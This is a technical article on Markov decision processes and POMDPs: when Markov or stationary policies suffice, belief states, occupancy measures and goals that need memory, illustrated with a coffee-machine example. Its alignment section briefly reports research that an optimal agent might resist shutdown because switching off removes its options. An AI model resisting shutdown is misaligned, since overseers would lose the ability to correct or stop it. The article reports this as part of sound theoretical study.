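# Optimal policies under partial observability: belief-state reductions and when Markov policies suffice

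## Decision processes, histories and policies

A decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world it can only partly predict. At every step the agent picks an action, the world changes, and a numerical reward measures how good that step was. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward. Much of the theory is about what the agent must remember of everything it has seen and done to choose as well as possible.

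*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with the example of a robot navigating a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn or mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction. It can't identify a junction from a single observation, so it must also use information about where it has been. The University of Washington lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* point out that an optimal decision can require reasoning about the entire history of observations, even for an agent that knows perfectly how its environment works. The notes define a *state* as a summary that makes the rest of the past irrelevant to predicting the future. In classical mechanics, the positions and momenta of the bodies provide such a summary.

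*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) set out a general method for problems with many successive decisions. *A Markovian Decision Process* (Bellman, 1957) applied it to systems that change at random, with the inspection and repair of a factory machine as the example. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) considered the case where the controller has incomplete information about the state.

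### The two models

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a decision problem in which the agent sees the current state. It has five ingredients:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s;
- a starting state, or a probability distribution over starting states.

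The process is called Markov because, given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state do not depend on earlier states or actions.

A coffee machine at a takeaway kiosk can be modelled as an MDP with two states and two actions. The machine is either clean or clogged with scale, and a light on the front shows which. Each round, the attendant either brews a cup or descales the machine. The reward for brewing is the cup's value to the customer, which is 10 if the machine is clean and only 4 if it is scaled, because the coffee is bitter. After brewing, a clean machine stays clean with probability 0.75 and becomes scaled with probability 0.25, while a scaled machine stays scaled. Descaling has a reward of −2 and always leaves the machine clean.

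A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP whose state is hidden. It adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the action just taken and the state it led to. Suppose the light on the coffee machine breaks. The attendant can still listen to the pump, which either hums or rattles at the end of each round. A scaled machine rattles with probability 0.8 and a clean one with probability 0.2. The machine itself has not changed, but the attendant now has to guess its condition from the noise. An MDP is the special case of a POMDP in which the observation is the new state itself.

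A POMDP's definition must specify whether the agent observes its rewards. The kiosk attendant does not, because customers carry their cups away and the attendant never learns how good the coffee was. An attendant who tasted every cup would know what condition the machine had been in, and the problem would be much easier. *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States* (Jiang, 2025) assumes that each observation also reveals the reward, whereas Kaelbling and colleagues leave the reward out of what the agent observes.

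### Histories and policies

The history is everything the agent has observed and done up to the present step. In an MDP, it is the sequence of states and actions. In a POMDP, it is the sequence of actions and observations, (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ).

The number of possible histories grows quickly. The attendant with the broken light has 2 actions and hears one of 2 noises, so each round can go in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, and there are 4ᵗ possible histories after t rounds. That is 1,024 after five rounds, about a million after ten and about 1.1 trillion after twenty. Some papers, such as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026), let the agent make one observation before it first acts, which here would double each figure. The number of complete plans grows much faster. MIT's lecture slides *Discrete partially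 observable domains* (2025) count plans as trees that branch on each observation and name an action at every node. For ten rounds at the kiosk, such a tree has 1,023 nodes, so there are 2¹⁰²³ different trees, a number with 308 digits.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Policies differ in the information they use, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, arranges them in nested classes. For the coffee machine with a working light, the classes have the following sizes over ten rounds, counting only policies that never randomise.

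| Kind of policy | What the action may depend on | Number of deterministic policies |
|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | All states and actions so far | 2²⁰⁴⁶ |
| Markov | The current state and the time | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Stationary | The current state | 2² = 4 |

The exponent in the top row is the total number of state sequences for which the rule must specify an action: 2 in the first round, 4 in the second, up to 1,024 in the tenth. The agent's past actions don't increase this count because a deterministic rule already fixes them.

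Each kind of policy can also be randomised, so that it gives a probability for each action instead of a single action. The classes nest because a policy that can use more information doesn't have to use all of it, and a randomised policy can put probability 1 on one action. Randomising has drawbacks in practice. Grand-Clément gives the example of medicine, where it is hard to explain to practitioners why a patient's treatment should depend on a random number generator.

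Whether a Markov policy is stationary depends partly on how the state is defined. If the state includes the round number, so that "scaled in round 3" and "scaled in round 4" are different states, every Markov policy on the original states becomes a stationary policy on the new, larger set of states.

In a POMDP the agent can't follow a Markov policy on the hidden state, because it doesn't see that state. The closest alternative is a memoryless policy, which acts on the latest observation alone. The office robot would then do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Randomising helps a little, because a robot that could circle one loop forever under a deterministic rule will eventually take a different turn, but the robot will generally need memory to do well.

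### What counts as doing well

The agent maximises an objective, which reduces a stream of rewards to one number. Three objectives are standard, and each is an expectation over the random course of events.

The finite-horizon total is the expected sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. It suits problems with a known end, which are not very common. The discounted total covers infinitely many steps but multiplies the reward t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that the sum stays finite. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that one can read the discount as a risk of stopping, because the discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total when the process ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.8, the coffee machine would have a one in five chance of being scrapped after every round.

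The long-run average reward is the expected reward per step as the number of steps goes to infinity. Bellman proved in 1957 that the best total over N steps grows like N times a constant r, provided that the system can move from any state to any other in a single step whatever the decision. He noted that much weaker conditions are enough, as long as the system doesn't split into disconnected parts. At the kiosk, an attendant who brews when the machine is clean and descales when it isn't finds it clean in 80% of rounds in the long run and averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 a round. One who never descales averages 4. The average doesn't depend on the rewards in any finite opening stretch, so it is a poor criterion where early mistakes matter.

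### The Bellman equation

To find a good policy one could try them all. The Bellman equation avoids this by relating the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. Write V(s) for the highest expected discounted total that the agent can get from state s onwards. Then, for every state,

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead.

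With γ = 0.8, the coffee machine gives two equations:

- V(clean) is the larger of 10 + 0.8 × [0.75 V(clean) + 0.25 V(scaled)] for brewing and −2 + 0.8 V(clean) for descaling.
- V(scaled) is the larger of 4 + 0.8 V(scaled) for brewing and −2 + 0.8 V(clean) for descaling.

The solution is V(clean) = 40 and V(scaled) = 30. In the clean state, brewing gives 10 + 0.8 × (30 + 7.5) = 40 and descaling gives −2 + 32 = 30, so the attendant should brew. In the scaled state, brewing gives 4 + 24 = 28 and descaling gives −2 + 32 = 30, so the attendant should descale, even though brewing gives 6 more in the current round.

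We can compute these numbers by working backwards from the last round. With one round left, a clean machine is worth 10 and a scaled one 4. Putting those values into the right-hand side gives 16.8 and 7.2 with two rounds left. Repeating the step gives 21.52 and 11.44 with three, and further passes bring the values closer to 40 and 30. Grand-Clément proves that each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge and the equation can have only one solution.

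The early passes also show why time can matter. With two rounds left, brewing on a scaled machine is still the best choice, worth 7.2 against 6 for descaling, because too few rounds remain to benefit from a clean machine. With three or more rounds left, descaling is best. So the best policy for a fixed horizon is Markov but not stationary, while a single stationary rule is optimal for the infinite discounted problem. The attendant could gain nothing by also consulting the past, by a theorem about MDPs that holds under certain conditions.

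### Bayes' rule, and the history as a state

When the state is hidden, the agent needs to reason from what it observes to what is probably the case. The conditional probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). It has no value when P(B) = 0, a technicality that matters whenever an argument refers to situations a policy never reaches. Writing P(A and B) in both possible orders gives Bayes' rule:

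P(state | observation) = P(observation | state) × P(state) / P(observation).

The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all states.

Suppose the attendant starts with a clean machine, brews one cup and hears a rattle. Before the rattle, the chance of scale was 0.25. The probability that the machine is scaled and rattles is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the probability that it is clean and rattles is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. The chance of scale given the rattle is therefore 0.2 / 0.35, or about 57%. If the attendant brews again and hears a second rattle, the same calculation starting from 57% gives about 89%. If the rattle comes straight after descaling, the chance of scale is zero, since the machine is certainly clean. The latest observation is the same in all three cases, which is why a memoryless policy can perform so badly here.

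Jiang describes how to turn any POMDP into an MDP by taking the whole history as the state. When the agent takes action a and observes o, the next state is the old history with a and o appended. The probability of this transition is the probability of o given the history and the action. The reward for an action is its expected reward given the history. For example, after the history "brew, rattle" at the kiosk, brewing again has an expected reward of about 0.57 × 4 + 0.43 × 10 ≈ 6.6. It leads to the history "brew, rattle, brew, rattle" with probability 0.61 and to "brew, rattle, brew, hum" with probability 0.39.

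This reduction always works because the agent sees its own history, and the probabilities of the next history depend only on the current history and the action. It requires only that the history and the action determine the probabilities of the next observation, so the hidden state needs no special structure.

Using the full history as the state is also nearly useless for computation. Every history-dependent policy of the POMDP is a Markov policy of the new MDP, so the claim that Markov policies suffice is trivially true. Histories never repeat within a run, so the agent never revisits a state, and the number of states to solve for is the 4ᵗ from above. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), on testing ships' control systems, calls the full history infeasible as a state because it never stops growing. A useful reduction needs a smaller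 state that is still enough for choosing optimal actions. The classic candidate is the belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history.

### Why alignment researchers use these models

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Decision processes appeal to alignment theorists because the formalism separates the goal (the reward function) from the behaviour (the policy). Theorists can then prove what a highly capable agent would do with a given goal without knowing how to build it.

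In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) represent a designer's preferences by a reward function and a discount factor, and the agent by a policy that may depend on the full history of states and actions. They measure how badly a deployment goes by comparing it with two reference points, the value the designer would get with no agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They use MDPs in the main text "to simplify exposition" and generalise the definitions to POMDPs in an appendix.

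Other work studies what optimal agents have in common across many goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about finite, discounted MDPs. The theorem treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and the worry behind it is that an agent might resist shutdown because being switched off removes nearly all of its options. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) models shutdown in a POMDP, where the optimal agent stays on under any belief that gives continuing a higher expected reward than switching off.

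The models also fit AI agents built from large language models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes the older way of training language models with rewards as a single-step MDP, in which the model reads a prompt, writes one response and gets a score. It models an agent that searches the web or runs programs as a POMDP, because such an agent acts over many steps and sees only part of its environment. In its formulas, the agent chooses from its current observation, whereas in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), the agent chooses from the whole history of observations, actions and rewards. The two descriptions agree if the "observation" is the complete transcript of the session. They differ if older parts of the transcript have dropped out, because the agent then acts on only part of its history.

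## When a policy can ignore the past in a fully observed problem

When the light works, the kiosk attendant can ignore earlier rounds without doing any worse. Two theorems support this claim. The first, from 1966, shows that for any policy, some Markov policy has the same probability of each state-action pair at every step. The second shows that every finite discounted MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. The theorems rest on different assumptions, so it matters which one an argument uses.

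### Copying any policy with a Markov one

The state-action marginals of a policy π are the probabilities P_π(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), one for each time step, state and action. They record how often π does what and when, but not how one step is correlated with another. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved that for every policy π there is a randomised Markov policy φ with the same marginals at every step:

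P_φ(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = P_π(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) for all t, s and a.

Their version has finitely many states and one known starting state, and they call Markov policies "memoryless". The same proof works for any fixed initial distribution.

The construction is short. In state s at time t, φ plays each action with the probability that π plays it, given that π has reached s at time t:

φₜ(a | s) = P_π(aₜ = a | sₜ = s).

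In other words, the probability that φ plays a in s at time t is the fraction of π's runs in s at time t that play a next, regardless of how they got there. If π never reaches s at time t, the conditional probability is undefined, and φ can do anything there because it won't reach s at time t either.

The proof goes one step at a time. At t = 0 both policies face the same initial distribution over states, and φ picks actions in each state with the same probabilities as π, so the marginals match. Now suppose they match at time t − 1. The probability that π is in state s′ at time t is

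P_π(sₜ = s′) = Σ P_π(sₜ₋₁ = s, aₜ₋₁ = a) T(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all states s and actions a. The right-hand side depends on π only through its marginals at t − 1, which φ shares. So φ is in s′ at time t with the same probability. Multiplying by φₜ(a | s′) gives the probability of each state-action pair, and by construction the result is the same for both policies. This completes the induction. Mansour (1999), in *Markovian Policy*, puts the idea informally: two processes that have the same distribution over states, and then choose actions with the same probabilities, end up with the same distribution over states again.

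The proof uses the Markov property only in the displayed sum. The action π takes at t − 1 may reveal much about what happened earlier, but once s and a are known, that information doesn't change the probability of s′. If the next state also depended on the state two steps back, the sum would be wrong and the proof would fail.

### An example in which the correlation disappears

Suppose a process starts in state a or state b with equal probability and then always moves to state c, where the agent chooses L or R. The original policy plays L at c if the process started in a, and R if it started in b.

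The Markov version chooses actions at c in the same proportions as the runs that are in c at the second step. Half of those runs came through a and play L, and the other half came through b and play R, so the Markov version plays L and R with probability 1/2 each. Under both policies, the agent is in a or b with probability 1/2 each, then plays L or R at c with probability 1/2 each. The marginals are therefore the same, but the distributions over whole runs differ.

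| Run | Original policy | Markov version |
|---|---|---|
| a, then L at c | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| a, then R at c | 0 | 1/4 |
| b, then L at c | 0 | 1/4 |
| b, then R at c | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The Markov version of the policy has to randomise, even though the original does not. A deterministic Markov policy would always play the same action in state c, so it could not play L and R half the time each.

### Which objectives the theorem covers

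The expected reward at time t is Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) R(s, a), which depends only on the state-action marginals at t. If the reward is 1 for L and 3 for R, both policies in the example have an expected reward of 2. The finite-horizon total, the discounted total and the long-run average depend only on these expected rewards, so a policy and its Markov version have the same value under all three. Therefore, the best value over all history-dependent policies equals the best value over randomised Markov policies.

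The argument also holds when rewards change over time or when the objective is a nonlinear function of the marginals, such as how evenly the agent spreads its visits over the states. It doesn't cover objectives that depend on how the rounds are correlated, such as the chance that the machine stays clean for ten rounds in a row.

Constraints are also allowed, provided that they too depend only on marginals. Derman and Strauch wanted the theorem for constrained problems, where they knew that the best stationary policy may not be optimal. For example, suppose an agent starts in a room where it earns 1 per step, and can leave at any time for a room where it earns nothing and from which it can't return. The constraint is that its expected long-run share of time in the first room must not exceed one half. Under a stationary policy that leaves with any positive probability per step, the agent eventually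 leaves, so its share is 0. A stationary policy that never leaves has a share of 1, which violates the constraint. A Markov policy can leave with probability one half at the first step and never leave after that. Its expected share is exactly one half, the most that the constraint allows.

### Why the best policy can be deterministic and stationary

Every finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 has a deterministic stationary policy that does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy, including those that use the full history. This follows from dynamic programming.

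The proof starts from V, the unique solution of the Bellman equation. For each state, we pick an action that attains the maximum in that equation, and the policy always plays it there. The value of this policy solves the Bellman equation with the maximum replaced by the chosen action. This second equation also has only one solution, and V solves it, so the policy earns exactly V(s) from each state s.

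It remains to show that nothing earns more. Take any policy π and any history h that ends in state s. Let the agent follow π for one step and then, instead of playing on, collect a lump sum V(s′) for the state it lands in. It expects

Σ π(a | h) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ] ≤ maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ] = V(s).

The history affects only the weights π(a | h), and a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. Repeating this step shows that n steps of π followed by a lump sum are also worth at most V(s). The lump sum is discounted by γⁿ, so it goes to zero as n grows, and the value of π is therefore at most V(s). Grand-Clément gives the full argument.

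At the kiosk, with γ = 0.8, the attendant loses 2 relative to the best action with each brew on a scaled machine and 10 with each descaling of a clean one, discounted back to the start. These losses are the same whatever the attendant's reasons. An attendant who starts with a scaled machine and never descales it loses 2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 10, for a discounted return of 20 instead of 30.

With a fixed horizon, the same reasoning works backwards from the last step. The resulting policy is still deterministic and Markov but may depend on the time step, as He and Cevher (2023) note in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*.

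Optimal policies can still use the past. When two actions are equally good, an agent can choose between them based on its history, a coin flip or anything else, so Grand-Clément warns against speaking of "the" optimal policy. He also distinguishes policies that are optimal from one starting point from those that are optimal from every starting point. A policy that is optimal from only one may act badly in states it never reaches from there.

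In some problems, an optimal policy has to ignore the past. In covariance steering, a controller guides the average and spread of a noisy system's state towards a target. *On the Optimality of Markovian Policies for Chance-Constrained Covariance Steering* (2026) considers controllers whose action is a linear function of all past states plus a constant, under limits on the probability of breaking a constraint. It proves that any optimal controller of this kind acts on the current state alone, with probability 1. The proof works backwards from the last step, showing at each step that the optimal controller and its Markov version can't differ.

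Derman and Strauch's theorem applies to any policy, good or bad, which is useful when the policy is given, for instance because it produced some data. It also holds under constraints. But the Markov policy may need to randomise and depend on the time step, and it may have to be reconstructed if the initial distribution changes. The dynamic programming theorem removes all three complications, but it applies only to optimal policies and requires an objective that is a sum of per-step terms, with no side constraints.

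### Occupancy measures

For a discounted objective, there is no need to match the marginals at every step separately. It is enough to match their discounted sum,

μ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over all time steps. This is the policy's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The value of the policy is Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a), so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value.

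Because there is less to match, a simpler policy can do it. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that any policy's occupancy measure can also come from a stationary policy, which they call "Markovian". The policy plays a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / m(s), where m(s) is the sum of μ(s, b) over all actions b. To see why this works in a finite MDP, write p₀ for the initial distribution. Every visit to a state is either a start there or an arrival from somewhere else, so

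m(s′) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ μ(s, a) T(s, a, s′).

If we replace μ(s, a) with m(s) times the stationary policy's probability of choosing a in s, we get the equation for the stationary policy's visits. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the two policies have the same visits.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the result with one state and two actions, one that loops back and one that ends the run. The original policy loops a fixed number of times and then stops. With two loops and γ = 0.8, the discounted number of loops is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and the discounted number of stops is 0.64. The stationary copy loops with probability 1.8 / 2.44, about 0.74, and stops with probability 0.26, which gives the same discounted counts. But the original always takes three actions, while the copy averages 3.8 and takes exactly three in only 14% of runs. The copy's probabilities also depend on the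 discount factor. And because the copy matches only the total over time, it would no longer earn the same as the original if the reward for stopping varied from step to step, whereas Derman and Strauch's Markov policy still would.

The theorem of Laroche and colleagues also covers infinite state and action sets and undiscounted problems if the state-action pairs can be divided into countably many groups, each of which the policy visits a finite expected number of times. A discount factor below 1 guarantees this condition. Without it, a matching stationary policy may not exist.

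This result is useful for learning from recorded behaviour. Many guarantees for learning algorithms assume that a single stationary policy produced the data, but medical records, for example, often mix the decisions of doctors with different habits. Laroche and colleagues extend one family of such guarantees to data from any policy by replacing the real policy with its stationary copy. The estimate of the copy has to weight each recorded action by γᵗ, because plain counts would be biased. The method doesn't extend to algorithms that learn from whole runs. A Decision Transformer, for example, learns which actions tend to accompany a high total reward, and it can be sensitive to the correlations that the copy loses.

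Occupancy measures give a second proof that a deterministic stationary policy is optimal. As Grand-Clément explains, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, whose corners come from deterministic stationary policies. The value is linear in μ, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* use the Bellman equation to find the best stationary policy, then match occupancy measures, one starting state at a time, to show that history-dependent policies can't beat it. The appendix of *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) reaches the same conclusion by first replacing the history-dependent policy with a Markov one.

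Constraints can force an agent to randomise because a limit on an expected cost cuts the polytope and creates new corners that no deterministic policy reaches. Suppose the kiosk's owner allows descaling in at most 10% of rounds in the long run. The machine must go from clean to scaled as often as it goes back, and a brew on a clean machine scales it a quarter of the time, so the attendant can brew on a clean machine in at most 40% of rounds. That leaves 50% for brewing bitter coffee on a scaled machine, which gives an average reward of 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 5.8 a round. The attendant achieves this average by descaling a scaled machine with probability 1/6. The best deterministic stationary policy that obeys the limit never descales, and averages 4.

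### Continuous time

In a continuous-time jump process, the state stays constant for a random time and then jumps, and the agent can change its action between jumps. Time isn't divided into steps, so induction over steps is impossible.

In *Sufficiency of Markov Policies for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes*, Feinberg, Mandava and Shiryaev (2020) instead use Kolmogorov's forward equation, which describes how probability flows into and out of each set of states over time. They define the Markov policy as before, by conditioning on the state at time t, and show that it satisfies the same forward equation as the original policy. If, with probability 1, the process makes only finitely many jumps in any finite time under the Markov policy, the equation has a single solution and the marginals match. Bounded jump rates are enough to ensure that the number of jumps is finite.

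If the process can explode, meaning that infinitely many jumps occur in a finite time, Feinberg and colleagues prove only that the Markov policy's probability for any set of state-action pairs is at most the original policy's. It may be lower because some probability may be lost in the explosion. They leave open whether the two are always equal. The inequality is enough for them to conclude that, when minimising costs, the Markov policy does at least as well on both discounted and average cost.

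Randomising also has a different meaning in continuous time. Choosing an action independently at random at every instant may not define a proper random process, so a randomised policy instead uses a weighted average of the actions' jump rates.

### Where the guarantees stop

Derman and Strauch's Markov policy is built for one initial distribution and may not match the original policy under another. In the a, b, c example, suppose L gives a reward of 1 and R gives 0. The original policy earns 1 when the process starts in a and 0 when it starts in b. The coin-tossing version earns 1/2 on average from either state, so the two policies have the same expected reward only if both starts are equally likely. If the process starts in a 90% of the time, the original earns 0.9 on average and the coin-tossing version still earns 0.5. A new Markov policy that plays L with probability 0.9 would match the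 original again. RL Theory states more generally that for some history-dependent policies, no single stationary policy has the same value at every state.

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study a team in which an unknown, fixed group of members has been compromised. These members see the team's planned joint action and can secretly replace their own part of it before the team acts. Sun and Wang prove that a deterministic Markov policy achieves the highest reward the team can guarantee against the worst such attack. They also prove that against any Markov team policy, some deterministic Markov attack is as damaging as any attack that uses the history.

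But if the team's policy uses the history, the insiders' best response may need the history too. Imagine that the team passes through a or b with equal probability, then c, then d, where it leaves by the left door if it came through a and by the right door if it came through b. At c an insider can lock one door. The state and the planned action at c are the same either way, so an insider who looks only at those will lock the wrong door half the time. An insider who remembers whether the team came through a or b can always lock the door it will use. The team is part of the insider's environment, so the theorem would apply again if the state included the team's memory.

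Sun and Wang's result also assumes that the attackers have no limit on their total replacements across steps, and that they see the team's plan before they act. If the attackers must choose without seeing the plan, the team may need to randomise. In Sun and Wang's example, the team earns 1 if its choice of 0 or 1 differs from the attacker's. A coin toss guarantees an expected payoff of 1/2, while any fixed choice guarantees nothing.

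Uncertainty about the transition probabilities can also make the past useful. Grand-Clément describes an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions, one of which always leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, without knowing which is which. The goal is the highest guaranteed value. With γ = 0.8, no Markov policy can guarantee more than about 1.11. An agent that picks at random once, sees the result and then sticks with the action that works gets about 1.82. Each possible transition law gives an ordinary MDP, but the agent can learn which one it is in only from its history.

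### A checklist

To decide whether the past can be ignored in a given problem, check the following.

1. The agent sees the state, and the state and action together fix the probabilities of the next state. The latest observation in a POMDP usually fails this test. If there are only data to go on, *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* offers a statistical test of the Markov property.
2. The transition probabilities are known and don't depend on anything outside the state, including what other agents remember.
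3. The objective, and every constraint, can be worked out from the state-action marginals.
4. For an argument that swaps a given policy for its Markov version, the initial distribution is fixed, and the replacement may randomise and depend on time.
5. For an argument that needs a deterministic stationary policy, the states and actions are finite, the rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon, and there are no side constraints.
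6. The conclusion concerns expected values or how often things happen at each step, and not what a whole run looks like.

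## Goals that make the past matter

An agent that sees the state and knows how the world works may still need its past because of its goal. Suppose an agent has earned a reward of either 0 or 1, with equal chance, and is now in the same state either way. It wants a total of at least 2, and it can take either a sure 1 or a gamble that gives 2 or 0 with equal chance.

If the agent always takes the sure 1, it succeeds only when it has already earned 1, which is half the time. If it always gambles, it succeeds when the gamble pays, which is also half the time. A Markov policy can only pick one of these actions or randomise between them, so every Markov policy succeeds with probability 0.5. An agent can do better by using its past earnings. If it has already earned 1, it takes the sure 1 and always succeeds. If it has earned 0, it gambles and succeeds half the time. Its overall probability of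 success is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

| Policy | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 | Chance of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always gamble | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Toss a coin between them | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Gamble only with 0 in hand | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The expected total is 1.5 in every row, so these policies are equally good under the standard objectives. Derman and Strauch's construction turns the policy in the last row into the coin toss in the row above. The marginals stay the same, but the choice no longer depends on past earnings.

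### Adding what is missing to the state

If two histories end in the same state but no next action is best after both, the state leaves out something that the goal depends on. The usual repair is state augmentation, which adds the missing quantity to the state.

In the example, the missing quantity is past earnings. We replace the single state with two, "earned 0" and "earned 1", and let the only reward be 1 at the end if the total is at least 2. The expected reward is now the probability of success. In "earned 0", taking the sure 1 succeeds with probability 0 and gambling succeeds with probability 0.5. In "earned 1", the probabilities are 1 and 0.5. The best policy gambles only in "earned 0" and succeeds with probability 0.75. It is deterministic and Markov on the new states, and no policy with more memory can do better.

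The agent must be able to update the added quantity from its previous value and the latest step, and it must be possible to write the goal as an expected sum of rewards on the enlarged state. The full history meets both conditions for any goal that is the expected value of some function of the run, so the difficulty is finding a smaller quantity that also meets them.

A reward machine is a compact form of memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes it as a finite automaton that summarises the part of the history relevant to reward. Suppose the kiosk's customers leave a tip after every third good cup in a row. An automaton with three states, for 0, 1 and 2 good cups so far, is enough memory for a day of any length. Combined with the two states of the coffee machine, it gives an MDP with six states.

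Whether a goal depends on the past is therefore determined by how the modeller defines the state. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes this explicit by defining preferences with respect to a chosen system of states.

With discounting, past earnings alone may not be enough, because the agent also needs to know how much future rewards still count. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) combine both in a single number called the stock, an idea from a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott. After each reward r, the stock changes from c to (c + r) / γ. Dividing by γ puts the stock on the same scale as rewards discounted from the current step. For example, if γ = 0.8 and the agent wants a discounted total of at least 2, it starts with a stock of −2. If the first reward is 1, the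 stock becomes (−2 + 1) / 0.8 = −1.25, so the agent needs a discounted total of at least 1.25 from then on.

This works for goals where rescaling every outcome by γ doesn't change the order of preference. A target meets this condition because rescaling doesn't change whether the stock plus future rewards ends up above or below zero. Ávila Pires and colleagues apply the method to several problems that researchers had treated separately, such as maximising the average return in the worst cases and keeping several quantities near a set point. They also trained a single agent to finish the video game Pong with a specific score, which they set through the initial stock.

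Some risk-averse goals need no extra memory. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, mention exponential utility as one of them. If the agent values an undiscounted total x at −e^(−x), then past earnings of w multiply the value of every future by the same positive number, e^(−w). The ranking of the options stays the same, so the agent can ignore w.

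### Variance and quantiles

Investors and engineers often want a high total that is also predictable. Mannor and Tsitsiklis show with a two-step example why this can require memory. The agent can stop immediately and get 0, or accept a random reward of 0 or 1 and move to a second state, where it chooses a reward of 0 or 1. The goal is the highest expected total with zero variance. A Markov policy that accepts the random reward can't cancel its variance, so the best Markov policy stops and gets 0. A policy that remembers the first reward can choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that its total is always 1.

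This policy turns down a free reward after a lucky start, so the goal isn't sensible even though the repair makes it computable. Mannor and Tsitsiklis acknowledge that variance can lead to such counterintuitive behaviour, and that an agent with unexpectedly high earnings may even seek losses.

When the variance of the total reward is constrained, randomised policies that use the time, the state and the reward earned so far can achieve everything that randomised history-dependent policies can. This is because the variance depends only on the mean and mean square of the total reward, and both are linear in the marginal distributions of the enlarged state, which combines the original state with the reward so far.

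Randomising is essential here. Suppose one action pays exactly 0, another has a mean and a variance of 1, and the variance must not exceed 0.5. The only deterministic choice that meets this limit is the action that pays 0. An agent that picks the risky action with probability 0.25 has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of about 0.44. An agent that may not randomise can instead base its choice on an irrelevant random event from its past. Deterministic policies that use the full history can therefore beat deterministic policies that see only the time, state and earnings.

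Computing a good policy is hard even on the enlarged state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether any policy has zero variance is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. In their construction, half the time the run ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent meets a list of numbers and must add or subtract each one. It can guarantee a total of 0, and therefore zero variance, only if the numbers split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether they do is a well-known hard problem.

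If the rewards are whole numbers between -K and K, the total earned over T steps can take at most 2KT + 1 values, so the enlarged problem is manageable when K is small. But finding the best policy that ignores the agent's earnings remains hard even when all the numbers are small.

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, maximise the mean of the total reward R minus λ times its variance. The variance is the smallest value of E[(R − y)²] over all numbers y, so they fix y and maximise E[R − λ(R − y)²], then adjust y in an outer search. For a fixed y, this is the expected value of a function of R, so dynamic programming can solve it once the state includes past earnings. The best policy is deterministic on this enlarged state, whereas a limit on variance may force the agent to randomise. Their algorithm is guaranteed to reach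 a local optimum, but a global one only in special cases such as a standard portfolio problem.

Value-at-risk needs a similar search. At level α, it is the smallest number λ such that the total is at most λ with probability α or more. In the opening example, the policy that depends on past earnings has a value-at-risk of 2 at level 0.3, because its total is 0 only a quarter of the time. Every Markov policy has a total of 1 or less half the time, so its value-at-risk is at most 1.

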